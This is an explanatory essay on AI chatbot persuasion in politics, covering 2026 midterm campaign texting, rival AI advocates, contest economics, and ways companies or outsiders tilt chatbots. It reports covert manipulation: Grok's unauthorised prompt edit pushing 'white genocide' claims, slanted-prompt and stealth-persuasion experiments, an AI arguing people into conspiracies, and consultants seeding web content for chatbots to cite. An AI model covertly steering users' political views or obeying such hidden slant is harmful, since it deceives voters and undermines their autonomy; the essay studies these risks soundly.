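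The experiment may overstate or understate what a real company could do. It may overstate the danger because the researchers picked an easy issue, paid people to keep chatting and added features that created openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. It may understate the danger because they deliberately gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade or give it biased sources. Participants had also used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

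### How human campaigns compare

Human campaigns also find it hard to persuade people. In a 2018 paper, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments on political advertisements, which had small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience.

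Velez and colleagues describe their stealth effect as comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on opinions of candidates. By that standard, a chatbot that drops hints about basic income for eight weeks shifts opinion about as much as an ordinary advertisement. Opinions of candidates are arguably harder to change, since voters usually know more about candidates than about basic income.

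In 1959, long before AI chatbots, the psychologist Carl Hovland was trying to explain why experiments found larger changes in attitude than surveys did. Chatbots probably show the same gap between experiments and ordinary life. But current campaigns have such small effects that a new method would not have to be very powerful to outperform them.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

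A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade people about politics when they raise the subject themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, over one week in September. About 5.75 per cent of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that includes academic research and help with government services. About 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent users asked whom or what to vote for.

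According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 per cent of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share.

Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reaches the same conclusion from a different set of Anthropic's data. But people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in judicial races and ballot measures, which get less publicity.

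These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who encounter a subject can be much higher. In the basic income experiment, the subject came up in about one conversation in thirty, but 60 per cent of the stealth group encountered it at least once because they had so many conversations. Similarly, if one conversation in two hundred is about the election, a sizeable minority of users could be discussing it at some point. The figures also come from a single company, whose users may not be typical.

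Velez and colleagues found similarly little interest on their own platform, where about 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3 per cent immigration and 0.04 per cent abortion. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. Political engagement is less of an obstacle to persuasion in a judicial race, where even people who follow politics closely may have no opinion of the candidates.

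### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns that wanted AI to converse with voters mostly tried text messaging. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and an AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells this service, worked on ten campaigns in 2025. By July 2026 it had worked on about 50 more and was aiming for over 100 that year.

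One of its clients was Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. The group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is about 0.9 per cent, almost exactly the response rate to the paid Meta advertisement.

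Other figures are similar. Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. Both the conversation and reply figures may be right if people receive several texts each, or if many replies are too short to count as conversations. A different campaign reported a reply rate of 1.7 per cent. All these numbers are low, even though they come from campaigns or their suppliers, who have an incentive to make them look good.

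The chatbot can't have contributed much to Taylor's win, which was by a wide margin. If 10,000 people had full conversations with it, and each was as effective as the overt conversation about basic income, the gain would have been about 2,100 votes among 1.1 million people. The true figure was probably lower, since some of the replies must have been very short.

Campaigns used these texts for purposes other than persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used a chatbot mainly to make voters feel that the campaign was listening. The chatbots also record what voters care about. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often. A campaign could use that information to write better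 advertisements for people who never replied.

AI can also write messages that need no reply, which avoids the problem of finding people willing to chat. Government Technology describes a Democratic candidate for Congress who used an AI app to send letters to tens of thousands of voters, each tailored to the person's work, neighbourhood and voting history. But tailoring has added little to persuasion in experiments, and people may throw the letters away unread.

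### When small shifts matter

The effect of a persuasive campaign on a whole electorate is roughly the share of voters it reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. The effect some time later is that product multiplied by the share that lasts. For example, if a conversation moves people by 21 percentage points but reaches only 2 per cent of voters, total support shifts by 0.42 points. If 15 per cent of the effect lasts, which is roughly the share that remained after five to ten months in the contest between AI and human experts, the shift falls to about 0.06 points.

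| Share of voters who have the conversation | Shift straight away (percentage points) | Shift if 15 per cent lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 2 per cent | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 10 per cent | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 50 per cent | 10.5 | 1.6 |

These are high estimates of the persuader's effect because they are based on the assumptions that nobody argues the other side and that the people who agree to talk are as persuadable as everyone else. The effect size also comes from an issue on which opinions change easily, unlike opinions of presidential candidates.

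Even so, 0.42 points is enough to decide a very close vote. Each person who switches subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the gap changes by 0.84 points, enough for a proposal losing by 49.6 per cent to 50.4 to pass narrowly. During Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court race, one analyst told Wisconsin Public Radio that the costly advertising would probably not change many votes, but that "you don't need to move the needle very much to win".

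The effect fades, so a campaign does best to reach people late. Texting suits this because a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day without volunteers.

The size of the effect also depends on the type of contest. Prominent elections are often close, but most voters have already made up their minds. In ballot measures and judicial races, people have weaker opinions and more of them ask a chatbot for help. Weaker opinions may explain why chatbots moved sceptics of the Massachusetts psychedelics measure far more than they moved Trump's or Harris's opponents. Many of these smaller contests are lopsided, as Wisconsin's was in 2026, so a small shift would not change the result. The greatest risk is in a close vote on a subject few people have thought about. An interest group might find such a vote in a local measure on rent control or a new tax.

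### Will exposure grow?

Sceptics think attention will remain scarce however persuasive models become. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results and cites Chen and colleagues' estimate as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But he considers persuasiveness the easy part, because a persuader must first get someone's attention and then change an opinion they may already hold firmly.

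In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. He argues that if these had worked well, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites the foreign propaganda campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models. None gained a real audience, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

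This argument works against the idea that AI can swing a national election by several points, but it is much weaker against smaller effects. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error would hide a half-point shift. Most of the $187 million also paid for advertisements made with AI's help, rather than conversations in which AI answers a voter's objections. The low reply rates to campaign texts are better evidence for Tadepalli's case, because they directly measure how hard it is to get voters into a conversation.

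Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but stresses that this is hard to know. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it is unclear to what extent people will choose to have long, information-dense political conversations when no researcher has asked them to.

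Other evidence suggests that exposure is rising. Anthropic says that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any previous American election. In July 2026 the New York Times reported that voters were photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them out. The sceptics rely on results from Chen and colleagues and from Velez and colleagues, but both teams say that the opportunities for persuasion may increase as people use chatbots more.

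Chen and colleagues also predict that chatbots will become more persuasive as people come to trust them. The eight-week experiment gives this only weak support. Trust in the assistant rose slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The stealth effect was larger among people who trusted the assistant, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A month is short compared with the years someone might rely on a real assistant, so the question is still open.

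People can also talk to AI more often without hearing more persuasion from it. Campaign chatbots argue for a side, but only about 1% of the people they contact engage with them. General assistants have a huge audience, but most people who ask them about an election want facts. A voter who asks an assistant to explain a ballot measure hears a one-sided case only if the company behind the assistant, or someone who influences its sources, has tilted the answer.

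## What happens when rival groups all use persuasive AI?

In almost all the experiments described so far, only one side made its case, but in real campaigns opponents respond. Suppose a tenants' union and a landlords' association run equally persuasive chatbots on a rent control measure. The union's chatbot raises support by ten points, the association's lowers it by ten, and opinion ends up where it began. On this view, AI persuasion leads to more campaigning without changing who wins.

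The opposing effects cancel out if the same people hear both sides, the two advocates are about equally persuasive, and the first effect has not faded by the time the second arrives. Campaigns will often not meet these conditions. Even identical technology can help one side more. In the 2024 American election experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters.

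### When people hear both sides

Political scientists were testing competing messages long before chatbots could write them. They mostly studied frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasize one consideration. For instance, a debate over whether a town should let a hate group hold a rally can be framed as a question of free speech or of public safety. Early experiments usually showed each person one frame, and opinions moved towards it.

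In 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported that when people heard both frames, the frames had much less influence, and people tended to choose the side that fitted their general political principles. This is better than the frames merely cancelling out. The average answer might be the same as if people had heard neither frame, but individual answers match people's own values more closely, which is about the best anyone could hope for when the dispute is over values.

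Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) then varied how strong the frames were and how often people saw them, using the rally and a proposal to limit urban growth. Two opposed frames of similar strength roughly offset each other. A strong frame beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more often, and a weak argument sometimes pushed people further towards the other side. "Strong" meant that people in an earlier test had found the frame persuasive, whether or not it was sound. If AI helps every group find a strong frame, their efforts may cancel out more often, but the public would also lose a rough filter against causes with little to support them.

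Timing matters too. In 2010, Chong and Druckman found that opposed messages offset each other when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people leaned towards the latest one because the effect of the first had faded. But people who weighed the information carefully as it arrived held on to their first opinion.

AI persuasion fades in a similar way. In the 19-model project, about 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Suppose that a month before a vote, one group's chatbot moves people 10 points towards its position, and on the eve of the vote a rival uses the same technology to move the same people 10 points back. If the effects simply add up, only 4 points of the first shift remain, so the rival finishes 6 points ahead. Both groups then have a reason to hold their conversations in the last few days, when voters have the least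 time to check dozens of claims.

Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) found nearly the opposite when people could choose what to read about health care policy. The first frame dominated, and people rejected later ones. Their opinions were as stable as if they had read the first frame several times.

Campaign texts resemble the 2010 experiments because the campaign decides when they arrive. Asking an assistant for help is closer to the health care experiment because the user decides what to ask and when to stop. The last advocate may therefore have the advantage in a texting campaign, and the first in a person's own research. But all these experiments used fixed messages. With a chatbot, an advocate can ask what the other side said and answer it point by point, which might weaken either pattern.

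### Two AI advocates on a question of fact

The largest studies of AI persuasion tested one side at a time. We know of no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which the same people heard AI advocates on both sides of a policy goal, though one may exist.

The closest evidence concerns factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either of them. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned at random, so the answer was wrong about half the time. In both formats,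 the AI had reference sources to cite.

The debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while with one adviser the share fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Because accuracy rose after the debate, the two debaters did not simply cancel each other out. Participants changed their answers less often after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but their changes were better.

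A lone adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the participant had started out right. About half of those participants abandoned the correct answer. When the adviser was right and the participant wrong, three quarters switched to the correct answer. In debates, participants corrected between a third and three fifths of their wrong answers, depending on how sure they had been. An opponent therefore weakens the effect of good advice as well as bad. If people could tell in advance which adviser was reliable, they would do better with that adviser alone than with two who disagree.

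The benefit of debate was clearest among people with mainstream views. After a debate, 71.1 per cent of their final answers were right, compared with 55.9 per cent after hearing from one adviser. For sceptics, the figures were 69.0 and 64.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was also small, though each person judged several claims.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a starker reversal. One AI first argued participants into a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell below its starting level. Large shifts towards the truth were also more common in a comparison of separate groups. When an AI argued against a conspiracy, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent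 when it argued for one. A rival campaign cannot offer the same kind of correction, because campaigns accuse each other of lying all the time and voters have no neutral researcher to tell them which accusation to believe.

In economic theory, competition might bring out the truth because an advocate gains by supplying awkward facts that its rival leaves out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) develops this idea for AI advisers and finds that competition can force them to reveal everything they know. The result requires the advisers' interests to have a suitable structure, and the listener to hear them all and draw the right conclusions. The last condition is demanding, and the paper cites work by other researchers proving that even finding the listener's best response can be computationally intractable in the worst case.

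A debate about facts also gives the honest side an advantage, because it can expose the other side's errors. Two chatbots arguing over whether a basic income would be worth a five per cent fall in working hours might agree on every fact. Neither would then have an error to expose, and there is no answer key for scoring the listener's judgement.

Rahman and colleagues' result is still encouraging for the factual part of such a dispute. If one group exaggerated the fall in hours, a rival AI might well help people notice. To find out whether two advocates help with the rest of the dispute, researchers would need a different measure of success. They could test whether people's final choices fit the values they expressed beforehand, as Sniderman and Theriault did, or whether people can state the other side's best reason.

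### Most people would hear only one side

Even if hearing both sides works well, it helps only the people who hear both. Suppose a conversation with either side's chatbot moves a person's opinion 10 points towards that side. Side A reaches 30 per cent of voters and side B reaches 10 per cent, and hearing one makes a person neither more nor less likely to hear the other. Then 27 per cent hear only A, 7 per cent hear only B, and 3 per cent hear both and end up where they started. Average opinion among all voters moves 2 points towards A, which is the 20-percentage-point difference in reach multiplied by 10 points.

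If each side reaches 30 per cent of voters, only 9 per cent hear both sides. Another 42 per cent hear one side, and half of them move 10 points one way while the other half move 10 points the other way. The average in an opinion poll does not change, so the effects appear to cancel out even though two large groups have moved apart.

| Share of voters each side reaches | Hear both sides | Hear one side only | Hear neither |
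|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 1.98 per cent | 98.01 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 18 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 9 per cent | 42 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 81 per cent | 18 per cent | 1 per cent |

The top row is closest to the current response to campaign chatbots. At that level, almost everyone who hears an AI advocate hears only one, but so few people hear any that the damage is slight. The share of the electorate that hears only one side peaks when each campaign reaches half of voters, so more reach could make matters worse for a long time before improving them.

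In practice the two audiences would not be independent. If both campaigns text the same undecided voters, the overlap grows, and at the extreme the same 30 per cent hear both sides and nobody hears only one. If each campaign talks to its own sympathisers, the overlap could vanish, and 60 per cent would hear only one side.

Whether voters move apart also depends on which side's chatbot they talk to. Suppose supporters of a policy average 70 on the scale and opponents average 30. The groups move to 60 and 40 if each side's chatbot talks to the other side's voters, but to 80 and 20 if each talks to its own. The overall average stays at 50 in both cases. Interest groups that want action have a reason to target their own supporters, since most of the signatures gained in the petition experiments came from people who already agreed with the cause.

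In a 2021 essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes worried that people who feared manipulation by a rival group's AI would keep themselves and their children away from it. At the extreme, society might split into isolated ideological groups that could hardly cooperate. Barnes considered the threat perhaps a tenth as large as the danger of AI systems pursuing their own aims, and thought companions and assistants that people used for months were a more likely route to it than brief conversations. Short conversations have since been found to shift opinions considerably, while eight weeks of hints from an assistant had little effect. But eight weeks on a research platform is very different from the emotional bond Barnes had in mind, so that part of the worry is largely untested.

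*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) considers whether persuaders might want a divided public. In its model, a ruling elite needs majority support to carry out a policy and can pay to shift opinion, with larger shifts costing disproportionately more. The elite does not know which of two policies it will want next year. Under these conditions, it never gains by pushing opinion further from an even split. If 70 per cent of people support its current policy, it may even prefer to bring that figure closer to 50, so that it would need to persuade only a few people if it later changed course.

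When persuasion gets cheaper, the elite can afford to shift public opinion further. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the size of the shift, and the elite values winning this year's policy just enough to pay for a shift of 10 percentage points. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, the elite can shift opinion by 20 points for the same amount.

When two elites have opposite aims, an even split is easy for a rival to capture once power changes hands, so each side also has a reason to push support beyond the rival's reach. If the rival can shift support by at most 20 points, a majority of 71 per cent would survive, but one of 65 per cent would fall to 45 per cent. Kunievsky finds that better persuasion technology can then either increase or reduce polarisation, depending on where opinion starts and which incentive is stronger.

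Two of his assumptions limit how far this applies to interest groups. He measures polarisation by how evenly people split on a yes-or-no question, so a calm disagreement counts the same as a bitter one. He also assumes that opinion stays where an elite has moved it until someone pays to move it again. If opinions drift back as quickly as they did after the contest with human experts, neither side can keep its gains, and both have to pay for persuasion again at the next vote.

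### What the contest costs

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock calculated how much rivals would spend on this kind of contest. In his simplest version, a group's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so if group A spends *x* and group B spends *y*, A wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the prize is worth *V* to each group, A's expected net gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

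A should keep spending until one more pound adds only a pound to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. B faces the same calculation, so the two spend equal amounts, and setting *x* equal to *y* gives *V*/4 each. For a prize of £4 million, each spends £1 million. Together they spend half the value of the prize, yet their odds are even, as they would have been if neither had spent anything.

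AI could change this contest in several ways.

| What changes | What each group spends on a £4 million prize | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1 million | 1 in 2 |
| Conversations cost both groups half as much | £1 million, for twice as many conversations | 1 in 2 |
| Effort becomes twice as decisive for both | £2 million | 1 in 2 |
| A's effort becomes twice as effective | About £0.9 million | 2 in 3 |

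In the second row, cheap AI leaves each group's spending unchanged, and each group talks to more people. In the third row, the outcome depends more on effort and less on luck, so a group that spends twice as much as its rival wins four times in five instead of two times in three. The chance of winning becomes *x*²/(*x*² + *y*²), and each group spends *V*/2. Together they spend the full value of the prize, and their odds are still even.

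Neither group can safely stop using persuasive AI, because the other would then win. This may be why the West Virginia candidate who disliked AI used a campaign chatbot anyway. A group that relies on human persuaders is several points less persuasive per conversation than one that uses AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the subject and 5.4 among those who knew more. The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

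In the fourth row, A's chance is 2*x*/(2*x* + *y*). Both groups spend two ninths of the prize, and A wins two thirds of the time. A moderate difference between commercial models would matter less. In the November 2025 comparison, the most persuasive model won over roughly 1.6 times as many people as the least persuasive. If that difference carried over fully into a campaign, the group with the better model would have a 61 per cent chance of winning under Tullock's formula.

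A real campaign would probably show a smaller advantage, because Tullock's contest counts only effort and leaves out the merits of the proposal and what voters already think. It also treats the money spent as wasted, which overstates the loss if the conversations teach people something. Its main use here is to show that two groups can cancel out each other's influence on the result and still be worse off for having competed.

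### Does cheap advocacy help groups with little money?

Tullock's two groups each act as a single spender, but many real groups cannot. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a change in housing rules would earn five landlords £10 million in total and cost two million tenants the same amount. Each landlord stands to gain £2 million and will gladly help pay for a campaign. Each tenant stands to lose £5 and can hope that somebody else will do the work. If the tenants raise a tenth of what the landlords spend, Tullock's simplest formula gives them one chance in eleven of winning, although they have as much at stake as the landlords.

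One hopeful possibility is that AI makes campaigning so cheap that this matters less. Olson pointed out that a group can still get what it wants if one member cares enough to pay the full cost. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 and 10,000 of them would cost more than £320,000. At five cents each, 10,000 conversations with a language model cost $500, which a single determined tenant could pay.

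Groups can lack writers as well as money. Barnes noted that American universities, newsrooms and creative professions lean left, which leaves populist causes short of people able and willing to write for them. AI could fill that gap. Summerfield and colleagues mention research in which women contributed a wider range of ideas when an AI joined mixed groups of Afghan citizens discussing contentious politics. That AI was supporting a discussion, not campaigning, but the result suggests that AI can help people whom others tend to talk over.

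Summerfield and colleagues surveyed the evidence in 2024 and thought AI's main effect would be to produce persuasive material cheaply at roughly a human level. That would have helped poor groups catch up with rich ones, which already had good writers. But the best systems have since become more persuasive than skilled humans. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, so that a campaign with a better system beats a rival with a stronger case or more talented advocates.

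Small groups can rent most of the models that large groups can, and download others for free. Extra training is harder to get. The scoring model in the 19-model project was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, and collecting that many on Prolific, at $2.39 each, would cost about $135,000. A sympathetic university or a larger ally could do this once and share the results. Personal data matter less, because tailoring messages to individuals has added little to their persuasive effect.

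Finding people to talk to is the bigger obstacle, and a tenants' union pays as much to reach people as a landlords' association does. The full cost of a conversation with an unpaid volunteer recruited through Meta is $3.68, so the union's 10,000 conversations would cost $36,800 instead of $500. Groups with large memberships can avoid this cost if their members will start conversations with friends and neighbours, but wealthy groups can buy more advertisements and lobby officials too.

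On balance, cheap AI probably lets more groups compete, but not with equal chances of success. It helps most when a group already has an audience and lacks only the staff to answer everyone. An unknown group can use AI to argue its case very well, but it will still reach few people.

### Majorities that want incompatible things

Many interest groups campaign on separate proposals rather than on opposite sides of the same one. For example, a teachers' union wants more spending on schools, a taxpayers' association opposes tax rises, and a third group campaigns against government debt. Each might persuade a majority, even though no government could satisfy all three at once.

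This can happen even when every voter's views are consistent. Suppose any new spending requires either a tax rise or borrowing, and three voters hold the following views.

| | More spending? | Tax rise? | Borrowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Every voter has a workable budget, but majorities want to spend the money and reject both ways of raising it. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a consistent result if it must accept any consistent set of individual views, count every person equally and treat every question in the same way.

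Persuasion on one issue can create this conflict where none existed. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 55 want to tax and spend, 10 want to borrow and spend, and 35 want no new spending, tax or borrowing. The spending has 65 supporters and the tax has 55, so the government can go ahead with both. The taxpayers' association then persuades 10 of the tax-and-spend voters that borrowing would be better. Each voter's views are still consistent, and 65 voters still want the spending, but only 45 now support the tax and 20 support borrowing, so neither way of paying for it has a majority.

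A campaign can also resolve the conflict. If the association went on to convince 16 of the 65 that the spending itself was unnecessary, the spending would no longer have majority support, and the three results would be consistent again. Whether persuasion pushes the results towards inconsistency depends on how voters combine their views and which of those views a campaign changes.

Issue-by-issue persuasion does seem likely to make the conflict more common, though, because single-issue groups have little reason to discuss the whole budget. The teachers' union and the taxpayers' association each do better if their chatbots don't discuss schools and tax together. Individuals could also end up with inconsistent views by agreeing with one chatbot on Monday and the other on Tuesday without comparing the two conversations.

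The experiments cannot show how often this would happen. Hackenburg and colleagues asked each participant about one policy at a time, so we can't tell whether people who became more supportive of new spending would also accept its cost. Researchers could find out by asking participants to choose between complete budgets after a conversation about one part of the budget.

Voters wanted both better services and lower taxes long before AI, and representative government has ways to reconcile these demands. A party has to put its promises in one manifesto, and a legislature has to pass one budget. Ballot measures are less effective at this because voters decide each question separately, so they can approve new spending and reject the tax to fund it on the same day.

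## Can AI companies, or those who feed their chatbots, tilt the contest?

Suppose the tenants' union and the landlords' association both rent their chatbots from the same company. The model's skill then gives neither an advantage. But the company can still favour the union by making the model argue badly for the landlords, or not at all.

Hackenburg and colleagues worry about campaigns that lack access to the best AI. The supplier-power argument instead holds that once every group has access, power passes to whoever decides what the model will argue for. If the company refused to serve the landlords and they used professional canvassers instead, each of their conversations would have a little over half the effect of one of the union's AI conversations, judging by the contest between AI and human experts. If both sides held the same number of conversations, the union would have a 65 per cent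 chance of winning under Tullock's simplest formula, without the company spending any money on the campaign.

The argument depends on the landlords having no good alternative and on the tilt moving opinion before anyone notices it. How far these conditions hold depends on how the company, or an outsider, tilts the contest.

### Refusing to help

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on political use, but they have moved in different directions. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids anyone to use the company's products for mass messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including campaign emails and texts, advertisements tailored to individuals, and public chatbots that talk to voters. Campaigns may still use the products for research, internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver. In 2024 OpenAI said it banned campaign applications because it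 did not yet know how effective its tools were at personalised persuasion. It now says the limits give the public and governments time to adapt. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped a ban on all lobbying and campaign content because it also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, but kept a ban on targeting voters. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, has no general ban on campaigning, lobbying or voter targeting. It does prohibit deception, such as concealing who sponsored a message or sending voters automated texts that hide their artificial origin. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test that counts requests for campaign content among the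 legitimate ones that its assistant, Claude, should help with. A texting chatbot like those campaigns used in the midterms would therefore break OpenAI's rules, but could comply with Anthropic's if it told voters it was an AI.

Neither company's rules single out a side, but a neutral ban can still have unequal effects. A ban on using AI for mass messages hurts a union with no paid writers more than an association that employs several. It is also unclear exactly what the rules cover. OpenAI's definition of campaigning leaves out causes that are not on a ballot. Its separate ban on lobbying may cover them, but its guidance on campaigning does not define lobbying. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that OpenAI's formal policy forbids any use for political campaigning, which is broader than the ban on mass messages.

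Refusal is probably the least dangerous way to tilt a contest, because the group knows the company has refused it and can complain or go elsewhere. It might have to settle for a weaker model, though even a small model that anyone can download can become fairly persuasive with extra training.

### Hidden instructions

A company can also keep the chatbot available to everyone but change how it answers. Most chatbots have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally cannot see.

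In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on the social network X, including replies to questions about baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

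One edit changed what a chatbot told people across a whole platform, but it was so clumsy that users noticed almost at once. An instruction to raise a subject only where it fits would be much harder to spot, though this kind of stealth persuasion had little effect in the eight-week basic income experiment.

Hidden instructions seem to matter more when people ask about the policy itself. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and gave a control group the model without a slant. Participants did not know which version they had.

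In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. Most of the slanted versions of the chatbot shifted participants' opinions in the direction of the slant, often against their party loyalties. For example, Democrats who talked to the conservative version favoured conservative proposals more than Democrats in the control group did.

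In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided spare money among four services. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. Participants changed their budgets most when the chatbot's slant opposed their party.

| Average change in share of the money (percentage points) | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
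| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

This is some of the most direct evidence on contested goals, because people dividing a fixed sum have to choose between things they value. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, compared with only about 6 per cent in the other task. People who recognised the slant were swayed just as much as those who did not, and people who knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. Still, the city was imaginary, the slant was strong, and the researchers measured the effect right after the conversation.

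An instruction can also change which values a chatbot emphasises without changing the facts it gives. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on American defence spending in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. Three versions of GPT-4 Turbo gave people the same accurate budget information. One framed it to favour cuts, for instance by stressing what the money could do for schools and health care. Another framed it to favour an increase, and the third was neutral. Among the 336 people in the analysis, those who talked to the version favouring cuts ended up wanting less defence spending, and those who talked to the version favouring an increase wanted more.

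Some people moved the other way. About a third of conservatives hardened their position after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, as did more than half of liberals after talking to the one that favoured an increase. If that pattern holds up, a company that framed every answer in one side's values would lose some of its influence by hardening opponents. But the study was small, exploratory and limited to one issue, and the researchers excluded 178 of their 514 recruits, many of whom had not finished. If people who disliked their chatbot's slant were more likely to give up, the results overstate how persuasive the framing was.

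Wise and colleagues' result is awkward for anyone trying to police chatbots, because a fact-checker would have passed all three versions.

### Slant learned in training

A model can also lean one way without anyone intending it, because of the text it learned from or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions. They compared the answers with those of legislators, judges and voters.

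Most models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions on different subjects cancelled out. A model might be to the left of committed Democrats on one subject and to the right of committed Republicans on another. An overall score is of little use to a tenants' union, which needs to know how the model leans on housing.

Aldahoul and colleagues also tested whether these leanings affect people. When they told a model to argue for one side of an issue, it moved opinion by more than 10 percentage points compared with an ordinary conversation. When the model had no such instruction, they detected no effect, and their margin of error ruled out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

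That is good evidence that unintended slant matters much less than deliberate slant, at least in a single conversation. Fisher and colleagues did find that even the neutral chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans more favourable to two proposals that liberals tend to support, which might suggest that unintended slant matters more. But the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot, so people may have warmed to an unfamiliar idea once they learned what it was.

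### Writing for chatbots to read

Outsiders cannot edit a chatbot's prompt, but they can publish material for it to find when it searches the web. Consultants call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting a website to the top of search results.

The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a plan that the consultancy Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, buying space on websites that chatbots already cite, and posting on Reddit and YouTube. It would then track the chatbots' answers to political questions and keep revising the material until those answers reflected Minogue's platform. Fees for such work range from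 a few hundred dollars a month to tens of thousands.

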